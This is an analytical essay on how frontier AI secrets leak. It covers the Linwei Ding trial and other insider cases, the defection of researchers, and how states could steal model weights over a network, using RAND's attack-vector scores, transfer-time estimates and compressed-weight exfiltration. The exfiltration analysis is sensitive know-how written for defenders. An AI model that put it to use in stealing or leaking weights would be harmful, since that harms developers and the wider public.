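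Ding spent the winter of 2022 to 2023 in China meeting investors. Several leading funds turned him and Yuan down, one because the plan lacked technical detail. At trial, prosecutors said that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked harder questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). He left Rongshu in April 2023 and applied in May to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. Prosecutors said he gave a Google vice-president as a reference, with an email address he had created himself, and downloaded voice-changing software the day before the incubator was due to call. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

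In October 2023 he incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The next month he told investors at an event in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing cluster of tens of thousands of chips. One slide described a plan to replicate and upgrade Google's platform and then adapt it to Chinese conditions. He was still on Google's payroll, and prosecutors said that a former intern had scanned his badge at Google's offices to make it look as though he was at work.

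Google nearly missed all this. In early December its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with information about other employees, and suspected that he was about to leave and poach colleagues. An investigator called him by video on 8 December, when it was 1 a.m. in China. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned that month. Google learned of the Beijing presentation from a tip on 29 December, searched his activity logs and went to the FBI. FBI agents broke down his door on 6 January 2024.

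The defence argued that he had only kept notes on his work, and that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had failed to protect them. It pointed to the 160,000 people with access, inconsistent confidentiality labels and material that Google had already published in patents. It also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, all the counts he faced, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

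Judge Vince Chhabria set aside Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict. He cited a lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, the defence for three months of home confinement.

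Reports of the sentence give different figures for the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and the Vietnamese news site Soha, in *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, put it at $2,500, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts it at $25,000. The lower figure is somewhat more likely because Miller writes for a specialist legal news service. Both Miller and Mint put restitution at a little under $190,000.

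The Justice Department is appealing against Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction. On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan, as The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported. According to The Wire China's account, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave MiraclePlus 7 per cent of Zhisuan. Both could be true if MiraclePlus never paid.

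### Was it espionage?

Ding's lawyers tried to get the espionage counts dismissed before the trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing. Chhabria refused in June 2025, ruling that the Economic Espionage Act requires only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself, according to Courthouse News Service's *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025).

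At the trial, prosecutors had evidence of Ding's dealings with the Chinese state. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank. He told the head of MiraclePlus that a state-owned company in Shanghai would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan.

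The evidence of espionage fell short because Ding finished uploading the files in spring 2023, before he approached state bodies between September and December. Prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with the state from as early as May 2022, and that downloading the files in December 2023 continued the same crime. Chhabria thought the first claim was a stretch and said prosecutors had never put the second to the jury. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". If Ding had copied the same files that autumn, the espionage convictions might well have stood.

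The legal answer therefore depended on a few months, which makes it a poor guide to whether a state gains from a theft. The government and state-owned companies are natural customers for anyone who sells AI computing in China, so an engineer who wants to get rich there will probably try to sell to the state, and what makes his company succeed will also serve national policy. Private and state interests would overlap in the same way in any country whose government buys a lot of computing.

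A foreign service that wanted Google's designs could approach an employee through a recruiter, a start-up offering a job or a friendly investor, and the employee might never know who was behind the approach. From the outside, such an operation would look much like Ding's career. But the evidence in his case favours private ambition. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. The ruling also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A professional service would be very unlikely to let its source advertise Google's technology on a public stage while he still worked there.

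American officials have described Ding's motive in different ways, and the earlier description has held up better. When prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, with theft alone, the US attorney said Ding was working "to enrich himself and two companies" in China, according to the US Department of Justice. After the verdict, a senior FBI official said he had stolen "on behalf of China's government".

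Ding's motive made little difference to Google's exposure. Thousands of pages of its secrets sat in a personal cloud account for more than a year, and any intelligence service that got into that account could have copied them without speaking to him. There is no evidence that one did.

The value of the documents is also in dispute. The prosecution's experts testified that they would let a rival skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Chhabria found that Ding never used them to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going, and Ding's lawyers cited this finding when they asked for a lighter sentence (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Both may be right, because the documents could have saved time for an established company with hundreds of engineers and a supply of chips, while Zhisuan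 had only Ding, two full-time employees and one part-timer.

Ding's case gives some idea of whether an insider could steal model weights. Even at a megabyte a page, his 14,000 pages would come to about 14 gigabytes, roughly a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3. He moved them in batches over about a year, and Google did not notice most of them until someone told it about his speech. An employee stealing a whole frontier model would have to get about a hundred times as much data past the company's monitoring, and would first need permission to read the files. But Google's failure to spot the smaller theft is a reason not to assume that every developer would catch the larger one.

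### Other insiders in court

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car programme, left to start a company that Uber soon bought. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets, and he pleaded guilty to one. In August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $756,000 in restitution and a $95,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His prison sentence was longer than Ding's, although his case involved no foreign state. President Trump pardoned him the following January.

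Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, a research company in the Los Angeles area. The files concerned military sensors for detecting missile launches and tracking missiles, not AI. He pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution, the US Department of Justice announced. Gong was not convicted of espionage, but his prison sentence was almost four times as long as Ding's, perhaps because the technology was military.

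These three American cases are too few to show what sentence an AI thief should expect, and they include only people who were caught. All three rested on copied files, which investigators could trace and show to a court. A researcher who explained a training technique over dinner would leave no such record, so prosecutions probably undercount the leaks that worried RAND's experts most.

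## What does a state gain when a researcher defects or is hired away?

A researcher who joins a foreign company can explain their former employer's techniques to new colleagues every day, usually without breaking any law. Knowledge can remain legally confidential after its holder leaves the job, contrary to Linwei Ding's view, but a court can order the return of a file much more easily than it can stop someone from using what they remember.

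### What a person carries

Much of an experienced researcher's knowledge is tacit, meaning that the person can use it but has never written it down and might struggle to. For example, researchers publish many more ideas for improving AI models than any company could test at full scale, and someone who has trained a frontier model knows which ones work.

Knowing which experiments failed is as useful as knowing which worked, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. A well-informed new hire could save a rival some of the cost of the experiments that come before a final training run. Published training costs, such as DeepSeek's, leave out that spending. The hire also knows which former colleagues are good and which are unhappy, so one move often leads to others.

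The skill of running a large training job is probably the hardest for a state to get any other way. A run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chips break down, and the model's error can suddenly jump. Staff must decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or change the settings, and a wrong decision can waste millions of dollars. People learn this by doing it, which is possible at only a few companies.

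A researcher who defects or is hired away can answer questions, adapt a method to different chips and notice when the new team is misapplying it. Stolen documents describe a system only as it was when they were copied, and their methods often depend on chips and software that the thief doesn't have. But researchers forget exact numbers, can leave again, and have some skills that depend on their old employer's tools. Like a stolen training recipe, their advice is of little use without the compute, data and engineers to act on it.

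### Qian Xuesen

The United States forced Qian Xuesen, often called the father of Chinese rocketry, to leave, so he wasn't a defector. He had come from China as a student in 1935, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany as a US Army colonel to question rocket scientists, including Wernher von Braun.

In June 1950 the army revoked Qian Xuesen's security clearance, alleging that he was a communist. He had attended meetings of a Communist Party group in Pasadena, but nobody showed that he had passed on any secrets. When he tried to ship his papers to China, officials seized them and later found nothing classified. The government declared him liable to deportation, then kept him under surveillance in Los Angeles County for years so that his technical knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in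 1955, during negotiations over American airmen held in China.

China put him in charge of its new missile research institute the following year. Admirers credit him with the Dongfeng ballistic missiles and with the research behind the Long March space rockets. He also set up research groups, chaired a university department of mechanics and coined the Chinese words for spaceflight and guided missile.

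It is hard to say how much Qian Xuesen contributed to China's missile progress. His official biographies, which his secretaries wrote at the Communist Party's request, cite no sources and appeared during a state campaign to make him a national hero. China also had Soviet help in the late 1950s, and its first ballistic missile, launched in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. By then Qian had been away from secret American work for ten years. He probably contributed more as an organiser and teacher, who knew what a missile programme needed and in what order, than as a source of American designs.

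If so, the five years of confinement made his technical knowledge out of date but did little to reduce the value of his judgement. They also gave him good reason to resent the United States. Dan Kimball, the navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did". An AI company that pays departing researchers to stay idle for some months would face the same limit, because many of their techniques would lose value in that time but they would still be able to run a research team.

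### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song's case is closer to what an AI developer might face, because he moved between companies rather than governments. He spent 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker. According to *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015), which draws on the court's verdicts, TSMC paid him an average of more than NT$36 million (over US$1 million) a year. In 2006 TSMC passed him over for promotion and moved him to a project he considered second-rate. He testified that he felt "frozen out", and he left in 2009.

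That August Liang became a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which belongs to the Samsung group. TSMC still held shares worth more than NT$100 million that he would forfeit if he joined a competitor within two years. He assured TSMC that he would not join Samsung, and the company paid him in instalments. In July 2011, two months after the last payment, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's chip design and manufacturing division.

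TSMC sued him. Travel records showed that he had spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea while teaching one three-hour course a week. A Korean law firm working for TSMC found that he had been teaching at Samsung's training institute, inside its factory complex, and that his ten students were Samsung employees. The case reminded the judge, Sung-mei Hsiung, of a Japanese steel engineer who had gone first to a university linked to the Korean steelmaker he was accused of supplying with secrets.

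Samsung began mass-producing chips with a new type of transistor in December 2014, at least six months before TSMC was due to. Brokers expected TSMC to lose more than US$1 billion of Apple's orders as a result. Liang reportedly persuaded Samsung to skip a generation of chips and go straight to the new transistor. Chen reports that Liang took five former colleagues with him, while other accounts put the number at more than 20.

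No court had direct evidence of what Liang told Samsung. TSMC's experts compared the two companies' chips under electron microscopes and found that Samsung's, which had once looked like IBM's, became more like TSMC's with each generation after 2009. They listed seven key manufacturing steps that were nearly identical. The similarities suggest that Liang leaked secrets, but Samsung may have begun some of the changes before he arrived, because a new generation of chips takes years to develop. Samsung also had large budgets and technology licensed from IBM. TSMC argued that even if Liang had leaked no secrets, he could have saved Samsung time and money by telling it which directions to take. That claim is more believable than the one about leaks, and no law could easily prevent that kind of help.

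Reports of the verdict differ. South China Morning Post's *Are Taiwan's job-hopping chip engineers traitors or patriots?* states that Taiwan's Supreme Court found Liang had handed TSMC's secrets to Samsung. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a Taiwanese law firm's summary, describes only orders about his future conduct. The courts barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff, and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The law firm's account is more detailed and fits Chen's. Fudzilla (2015) reported that Liang's lawyer objected that the non-compete agreement had already expired. It had ended in February 2011, and no Taiwanese court had previously barred someone from working for a rival after such an agreement expired.

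In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, where the share of usable chips improved. In a 2020 letter he wrote that his team had finished developing a 7-nanometre process, used for a generation of chips that the United States was trying to keep China from getting. He was in a dispute with the board at the time, so he had reason to stress his own importance. But a Huawei phone released in 2023 contained a chip made by a 7-nanometre process, as The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Traitor, From Samsung's Mercenary to China's Semiconductor Hero* described. Liang was still co-chief executive in October 2026, according to SETN's *梁孟松低調神隱4年？* (2026).

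SMIC has nevertheless stayed well behind TSMC, partly because export controls prevent it from buying the best machines. Samsung could buy those machines, and it briefly took the lead with Liang's help.

### Where a job move becomes a crime

Most moves to a foreign rival are legal. Someone who joins a competitor during a valid non-compete period breaks a contract, and the old employer can sue. California, where most of the leading US AI companies are based, does not enforce non-competes against employees, so a researcher there can resign and join a rival immediately.

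Trade secret law still applies, and it covers secrets that a person has memorised as well as copied files. But general skill belongs to the employee, and a court would struggle to separate a company's training recipe from a researcher's experience. An espionage conviction also requires proof that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, which prosecutors failed to prove against Ding.

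Taiwan increased its penalties for stealing trade secrets in 2022. Taking secrets vital to Taiwan's core technology for use in mainland China can now bring 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$100 million, according to Winston & Strawn's *Taiwan's MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching*. When employees leave for other countries, companies still rely mainly on contracts. In November 2025 TSMC sued its former executive Lo Wei-jen after he left for the American chipmaker Intel. Bloomberg's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reported that TSMC saw a high likelihood that he had leaked secrets. Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations had merit.

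### Recruiting experts and keeping them at home

China's best-known recruitment scheme was the Thousand Talents Plan, which offered posts and funding to scientists abroad, many of them of Chinese origin. Qiming, a programme run by the industry ministry, has replaced it. Security agencies in the United States, Canada and Australia regard such schemes as a channel for theft. Joining one is not in itself a crime in the United States, but hiding membership when applying for federal research money can be. Ding's application to a Shanghai programme shows why agencies worry, though most applicants are scientists looking for somewhere to do research.

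Private employers now offer AI researchers far more than any government scheme does. The American company Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million, and the founder of one start-up claimed an offer of $1.25 billion over four years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. Meta also agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. The Chinese government ordered the deal undone and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during its investigation.

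China has tightened its limits on travel by people in AI. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. They said officials chose individuals by their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. The ministry and both companies did not respond to requests for comment. Some researchers also had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other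 private firms*.

Chinese investment rules in force since 1 July restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. By September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). On 15 September, China began applying rules that allow exit bans on people deemed to endanger its industrial or technological security. Nobody outside the government knows how many AI staff these restrictions cover.

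These travel limits may keep a senior researcher from being hired away or approached at a conference abroad. But they also give younger engineers a reason to emigrate before they are important enough to be restricted, and give Chinese researchers overseas a reason not to return. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on researchers' travel and communication among the measures a company might need at the two highest security levels, and warn that such measures would reshape how the company works.

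### The cost of suspicion

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. MIT Technology Review later identified 77 cases, only 19 of which included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers trade secret theft as well as spying for a state. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by the end of 2021.

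Many of the academics among them faced charges of hiding Chinese jobs or funding, not passing on secrets. An FBI agent admitted making false statements in the investigation of Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer whom a judge acquitted in 2021. An appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a University of Kansas chemist, in 2024. By one estimate, about 250 scientists lost their jobs.

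The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then the department's head of national security, said a review had found no evidence of bias and that genuine security concerns had motivated the cases. He accepted that the programme's name had contributed to a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Supporters of stricter vetting point to Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal American jet engine technology and was sentenced to 20 years in prison. They also argue that secret foreign pay gives a government leverage over a researcher, and that checks can reveal it before any technology is lost. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted to create a successor to the programme, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

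The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. The survey does not show how many will leave, and frightened people may have been more likely to respond. The team also traced scientists through the addresses on their papers, and found that annual departures by those of Chinese descent rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 per cent. The prosecutions can explain only part of this, because the rise began years before them and Chinese universities were improving throughout.

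AI researchers have been less willing to leave. In 2025 Matt Sheehan and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions. So the exodus that critics feared has not happened in this field, at least among established researchers. Students deciding where to begin a career may respond differently.

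Even a few departures could matter a great deal, because a rival state gains more from one researcher who knows how to train a frontier model than from many ordinary recruits. If suspicion drives that researcher out, the rival pays nothing to get them. Asking every employee the same questions about foreign pay and obligations would keep most of the benefit that defenders of vetting want, and would give Chinese-born staff less reason to leave. Google could have caught Ding by watching his uploads more closely, without screening anyone by birthplace.

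## What does it take to steal model weights through a network?

A state that hires a rival's researchers gains their skills but not the model they worked on, because nobody can memorise the weights. Someone has to copy the files. A thief working through a network has to get into the company, reach the systems that hold the weights, read the weights unencrypted, and move them out unnoticed.

### The four hurdles

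Breaking into the network is usually the cheapest step. A large developer has thousands of employees with laptops, phones and passwords, and the thief needs only one of them to make a mistake. One competent person could get in within days or weeks for a few thousand dollars, usually by tricking an employee into giving up a login. Criminals reportedly rent out ready-made services for such attacks at $400 a month, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report that introduced the five-step scale of attackers.

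Careful staff make the theft more expensive, because the thief may then need a zero-day, which sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. One of the cheapest would use up the budget of a lone professional on RAND's scale, while one of the most expensive would take a quarter of the $10 million that a leading state might spend on a standard operation. Even security specialists are vulnerable to zero-days. Attackers used four to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian security company.

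Reaching the weights takes longer, because an ordinary employee's account seldom leads to them. The thief has to learn how the company's systems fit together and gain wider permissions. That takes an experienced team and probably months of work, though an insider who described the systems could save the team much of the search. The developer also needs the model in several settings, and each may hold a copy that the thief could target. RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the service to customers, and sites where another organisation runs it.

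If the developer has encrypted the weights well, a stolen file is useless without the key, and very few organisations could break the encryption directly. But the chips need the unencrypted weights to run the model, so the weights exist in readable form somewhere whenever the model is running. Extracting them takes people who understand the specialised machines that run AI models, and such people are scarce and expensive. If the developer has protected the keys badly, though, a thief who has got this far may need no further skill.

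Copying the weights out of a network takes more patience than skill. The files are so large that it could take anywhere from hours to most of a year, depending on how fast the thief risks copying them. State intruders often have the time because, according to RAND, most long-running intrusions of this kind last for years before anyone discovers them.

Many states could afford such a theft. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and American spy agencies carried out 231 such operations in 2011. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year. An FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, though this is a rival's estimate. By comparison, a standard state operation on RAND's scale involves up to 100 people for a year. Stealing a well-guarded model might take more than that, but a determined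 government could afford it.

### What RAND's experts thought attackers could do

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people from frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six government specialists in information security. It sorted its 38 attack vectors, or ways of advancing a theft of weights, into nine categories and asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a single operation has a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, for more than 80 per cent.

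The table gives the highest score that any vector in each category received.

| Category | Vectors | OC1: amateur | OC2: lone professional | OC3: crime syndicate or insider | OC4: standard state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misusing real logins | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking the access controls | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
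| Going around the main defences | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching isolated networks, eavesdropping | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A standard operation by a leading state has a better than 60 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one vector in eight of the nine categories. The exception is breaking access controls, for instance by defeating encryption, so even the best-resourced attackers are more likely to get around such controls than to break them. The experts gave an amateur with $1,000 roughly an even chance of tricking staff or using a known flaw the company had not yet fixed.

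The scores estimate the chance that an attack brings the thief closer to the weights, not the chance that it succeeds in stealing them. They assume the victim is an average technology company with ordinary security, and a frontier developer should be a harder target. The scores are also rough, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors and RAND combined their views into an approximate average.

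RAND counted eight attack vectors that probably only leading states can use, although nine rows of its score table fit that description. Six of the nine depend on people or physical force: planting a job candidate, pressuring the company as a whole, slipping past guards and locks, defeating protected hardware, staging an armed break-in, and carrying out a military takeover. The other three are hiding a weakness in a widely used security product, reconstructing weights from a model's answers, and picking up the signals that equipment gives off.

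Criminals can at least attempt most of the network routes that states use. A state's advantage in network attacks comes mainly from scale. A criminal gang might have one or two zero-days, while a state might have dozens, and a defence that holds when one layer fails may not hold when several fail at once. The experts scored direct access to zero-days in bulk at 2 for criminal gangs, 4 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one.

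Governments have legal ways to build such a stock. According to RAND, Chinese law requires people who find a software flaw to tell the state before they tell the software's maker, and the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. An earlier RAND study found that a zero-day typically went undetected by outsiders for five years, although each use risks exposing it.

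### Why one weak path is enough

A developer that spends heavily on its network can still lose its weights through a supplier, a forgotten copy or a bribed employee. In 2013 thieves got into the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. A breach at LastPass, which stores other people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on one employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

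If a developer cuts a thief's chance of success to 10 per cent on each of ten separate routes, a thief who can try all ten still has a 65 per cent chance of getting through on at least one. This figure somewhat overstates the danger, because a failed attempt may alert the company, and routes that share a defence tend to fail together. But a leading state has the resources for several attempts, and it can run more than 100 standard operations a year.

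A thief must pass all four hurdles, so even with an 80 per cent chance at each, the whole theft would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time. Most routes into a company also leave the thief facing the same later hurdles. A thief who came in through a supplier still has to read the weights and get them out, just like one who came in through an employee's phone. A developer may therefore gain more from making those later hurdles very hard than from trying to block every way in.

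That works only if the strong hurdle protects every copy of the weights. RAND uses extra copies as its example of how an otherwise secure system can fail, and its experts gave a standard state operation more than an 80 per cent chance of finding and using one. The problem is hard to remove because researchers routinely copy models to other servers to make their work easier. Some thefts avoid the network altogether, for instance when someone walks out with a storage device.

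### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed much more about physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, human intelligence and attacks on isolated systems. Academics seldom study these methods, and few attackers use them. The experts were especially divided over picking up the signals that equipment gives off and over access to large numbers of zero-days. Nearly all of them thought attacks specific to AI systems were too new to judge with confidence, and nearly all worried about insiders.

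The deepest disagreement was over whether any defence could stop a determined state. Some thought the measures RAND recommends against criminals and insiders would be enough against everybody. Others said no system could ever seriously slow a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND took a middle position in 2024, judging that defending an internet-connected system against such an operation was not feasible with existing products but might become possible with new equipment and government help.

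They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most. Others thought that limit was unnecessary or unworkable, since a company that trains models needs many people to work with them.

Secrecy probably explains some of this disagreement, because those who had worked for governments may have known of operations they could not describe to the others. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pessimists were better informed or had just spent their careers studying successful attacks.

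### How long the files take to move

Size is the main natural protection that weights have and other secrets lack. The published weights of Kimi K3 take up a little less than two terabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit a second, which many offices and some homes have, would carry two terabytes in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit a second, the same transfer would take about 185 days.

A thief inside a data centre could probably use a much faster connection than either, but a large and unusual flow of data is easy to see. How much a theft stands out depends on the company's normal traffic. If a chatbot sent ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million people, its output would be about 3 terabytes daily, and stealing a two-terabyte model in one day would add about two-thirds to that. If each person also received one image, the daily total would rise to roughly 150 terabytes, and the theft would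 add little more than 1 per cent. The ten pages and the image are rough assumptions, but they suggest that a theft would be harder to notice at a company whose products send a lot of pictures, sound and video.

A slower theft is less visible at any moment but gives the developer more time to find the intruder. If the developer has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, one that lasts 185 days would go unnoticed about one time in six, while one that lasts 12 days would go unnoticed almost nine times in ten.

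Smaller files are much easier to steal. RAND warned in 2024 that a less precise copy of a model, or even part of one, might be nearly as useful as the whole, and advised developers to assume that a model's effective size was a tenth or less of its size in memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which would cut the time needed to smuggle it out from months to days.

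| Data to move | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 185 days |
| The same, 16 times smaller | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| The same, 100 times smaller | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |

The evidence for the larger reductions is thin. Brown and colleagues checked the performance of shrunken models only for small ones. The two in their main tests had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The smaller lost 1.6 points on a general knowledge test when shrunk roughly 16-fold. The larger fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent when shrunk about tenfold, although the team had put much less computing into restoring it. For a 70-billion-parameter model shrunk more than 100-fold, they measured only how closely the numbers matched the originals, and did not fully test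 whether the model still worked well.

That measure suggested that big models lose less than small ones, so the result could be worse for developers than the quality tests imply. But a frontier model might lose the very abilities that made it worth stealing, since those are probably the most delicate. A thief who wanted to keep up with the owner would prefer the full files if they could get them.

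The estimate also covers only the last of the four hurdles, after the thief has broken in and can read the weights. Even there, shrinking the weights helps mainly on slow connections. Someone who can send data at a gigabit a second for one night without being noticed doesn't need to shrink them. The size of the weights protects a developer only if the developer monitors or limits its outgoing data.

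### Operation Aurora

No public case shows a state passing all four hurdles at a frontier AI company. The Operation Aurora intrusions, in the second half of 2009, show how far attackers could get at a technology company that took security seriously, though they were after files smaller than model weights. Google announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that in mid-December it had detected "a highly sophisticated and targeted attack" coming from China, and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies.

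Google did not say what it had lost. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program*, which drew on a New York Times report, the attackers took the source code of the system that checks passwords for Google's services. They started from one employee's computer in China and moved on to the computers of software developers at the company's headquarters. Stealing the code took about two days.

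Other victims reportedly included Intel and Adobe. The security company McAfee, which studied the attacks, said the intruders had targeted the systems in which engineers store and manage source code, as CRN's *RSA* reported. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, thought they had broken into at least 30 companies, perhaps as many as 100, and stolen source code from several. He added that they could have altered the code without the owners' knowledge, according to eWeek.

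McAfee thought the attackers were mainly after source code, while Google had evidence that a primary goal was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers had reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details but no messages. Both McAfee and Google may be right, since an intelligence service could want several things from the same break-in, and the code of a login system might help it read email later.

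It is not certain who ordered Operation Aurora. Nart Villeneuve, a researcher who tracked such intrusions, wrote in *Google's New Approach* (2010), the day after Google's announcement, that the Chinese government's role was unclear. In The Washington Times (2010), Kurtz called the operation an apparent government-sponsored attack on a company. He considered this a turning point, because earlier attacks of this quality had usually targeted governments and their contractors. The Chinese government denied any involvement. The choice of activists as targets suggests that a state was responsible, since criminals would have had little use for their email.

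Two days would have been far too short to take a modern model quietly. At 1 megabit a second, about 22 gigabytes could leave in that time, roughly a ninetieth of a two-terabyte model. The Aurora attackers barely faced the last hurdle because source code is so small, and the code had to be readable for Google's engineers to work on it. The case is therefore good evidence that a capable intruder can get in and reach what it wants within days, but we can learn little from it about the third and fourth hurdles. Google has also rebuilt much of its security since.

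### How AI changes the cost

RAND's scores reflect what experts judged attackers could do in 2024. RAND marked several vectors, including deceiving staff, as likely to change very rapidly, partly because language models had already begun to write convincing personal messages. Since then, AI models have also become much better at the technical side of intrusion.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning software flaws into working attacks. It was less sure that the model was much better in practice at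 finding new flaws.

If that is right, the most immediate danger comes from flaws that are already public. A company has days or weeks to install a patch before attackers learn to exploit the flaw, and a model that can quickly work out how to exploit it shortens that time. Such a model would be less useful for replacing a state's stock of zero-days, at least until models are clearly better at finding unknown flaws.

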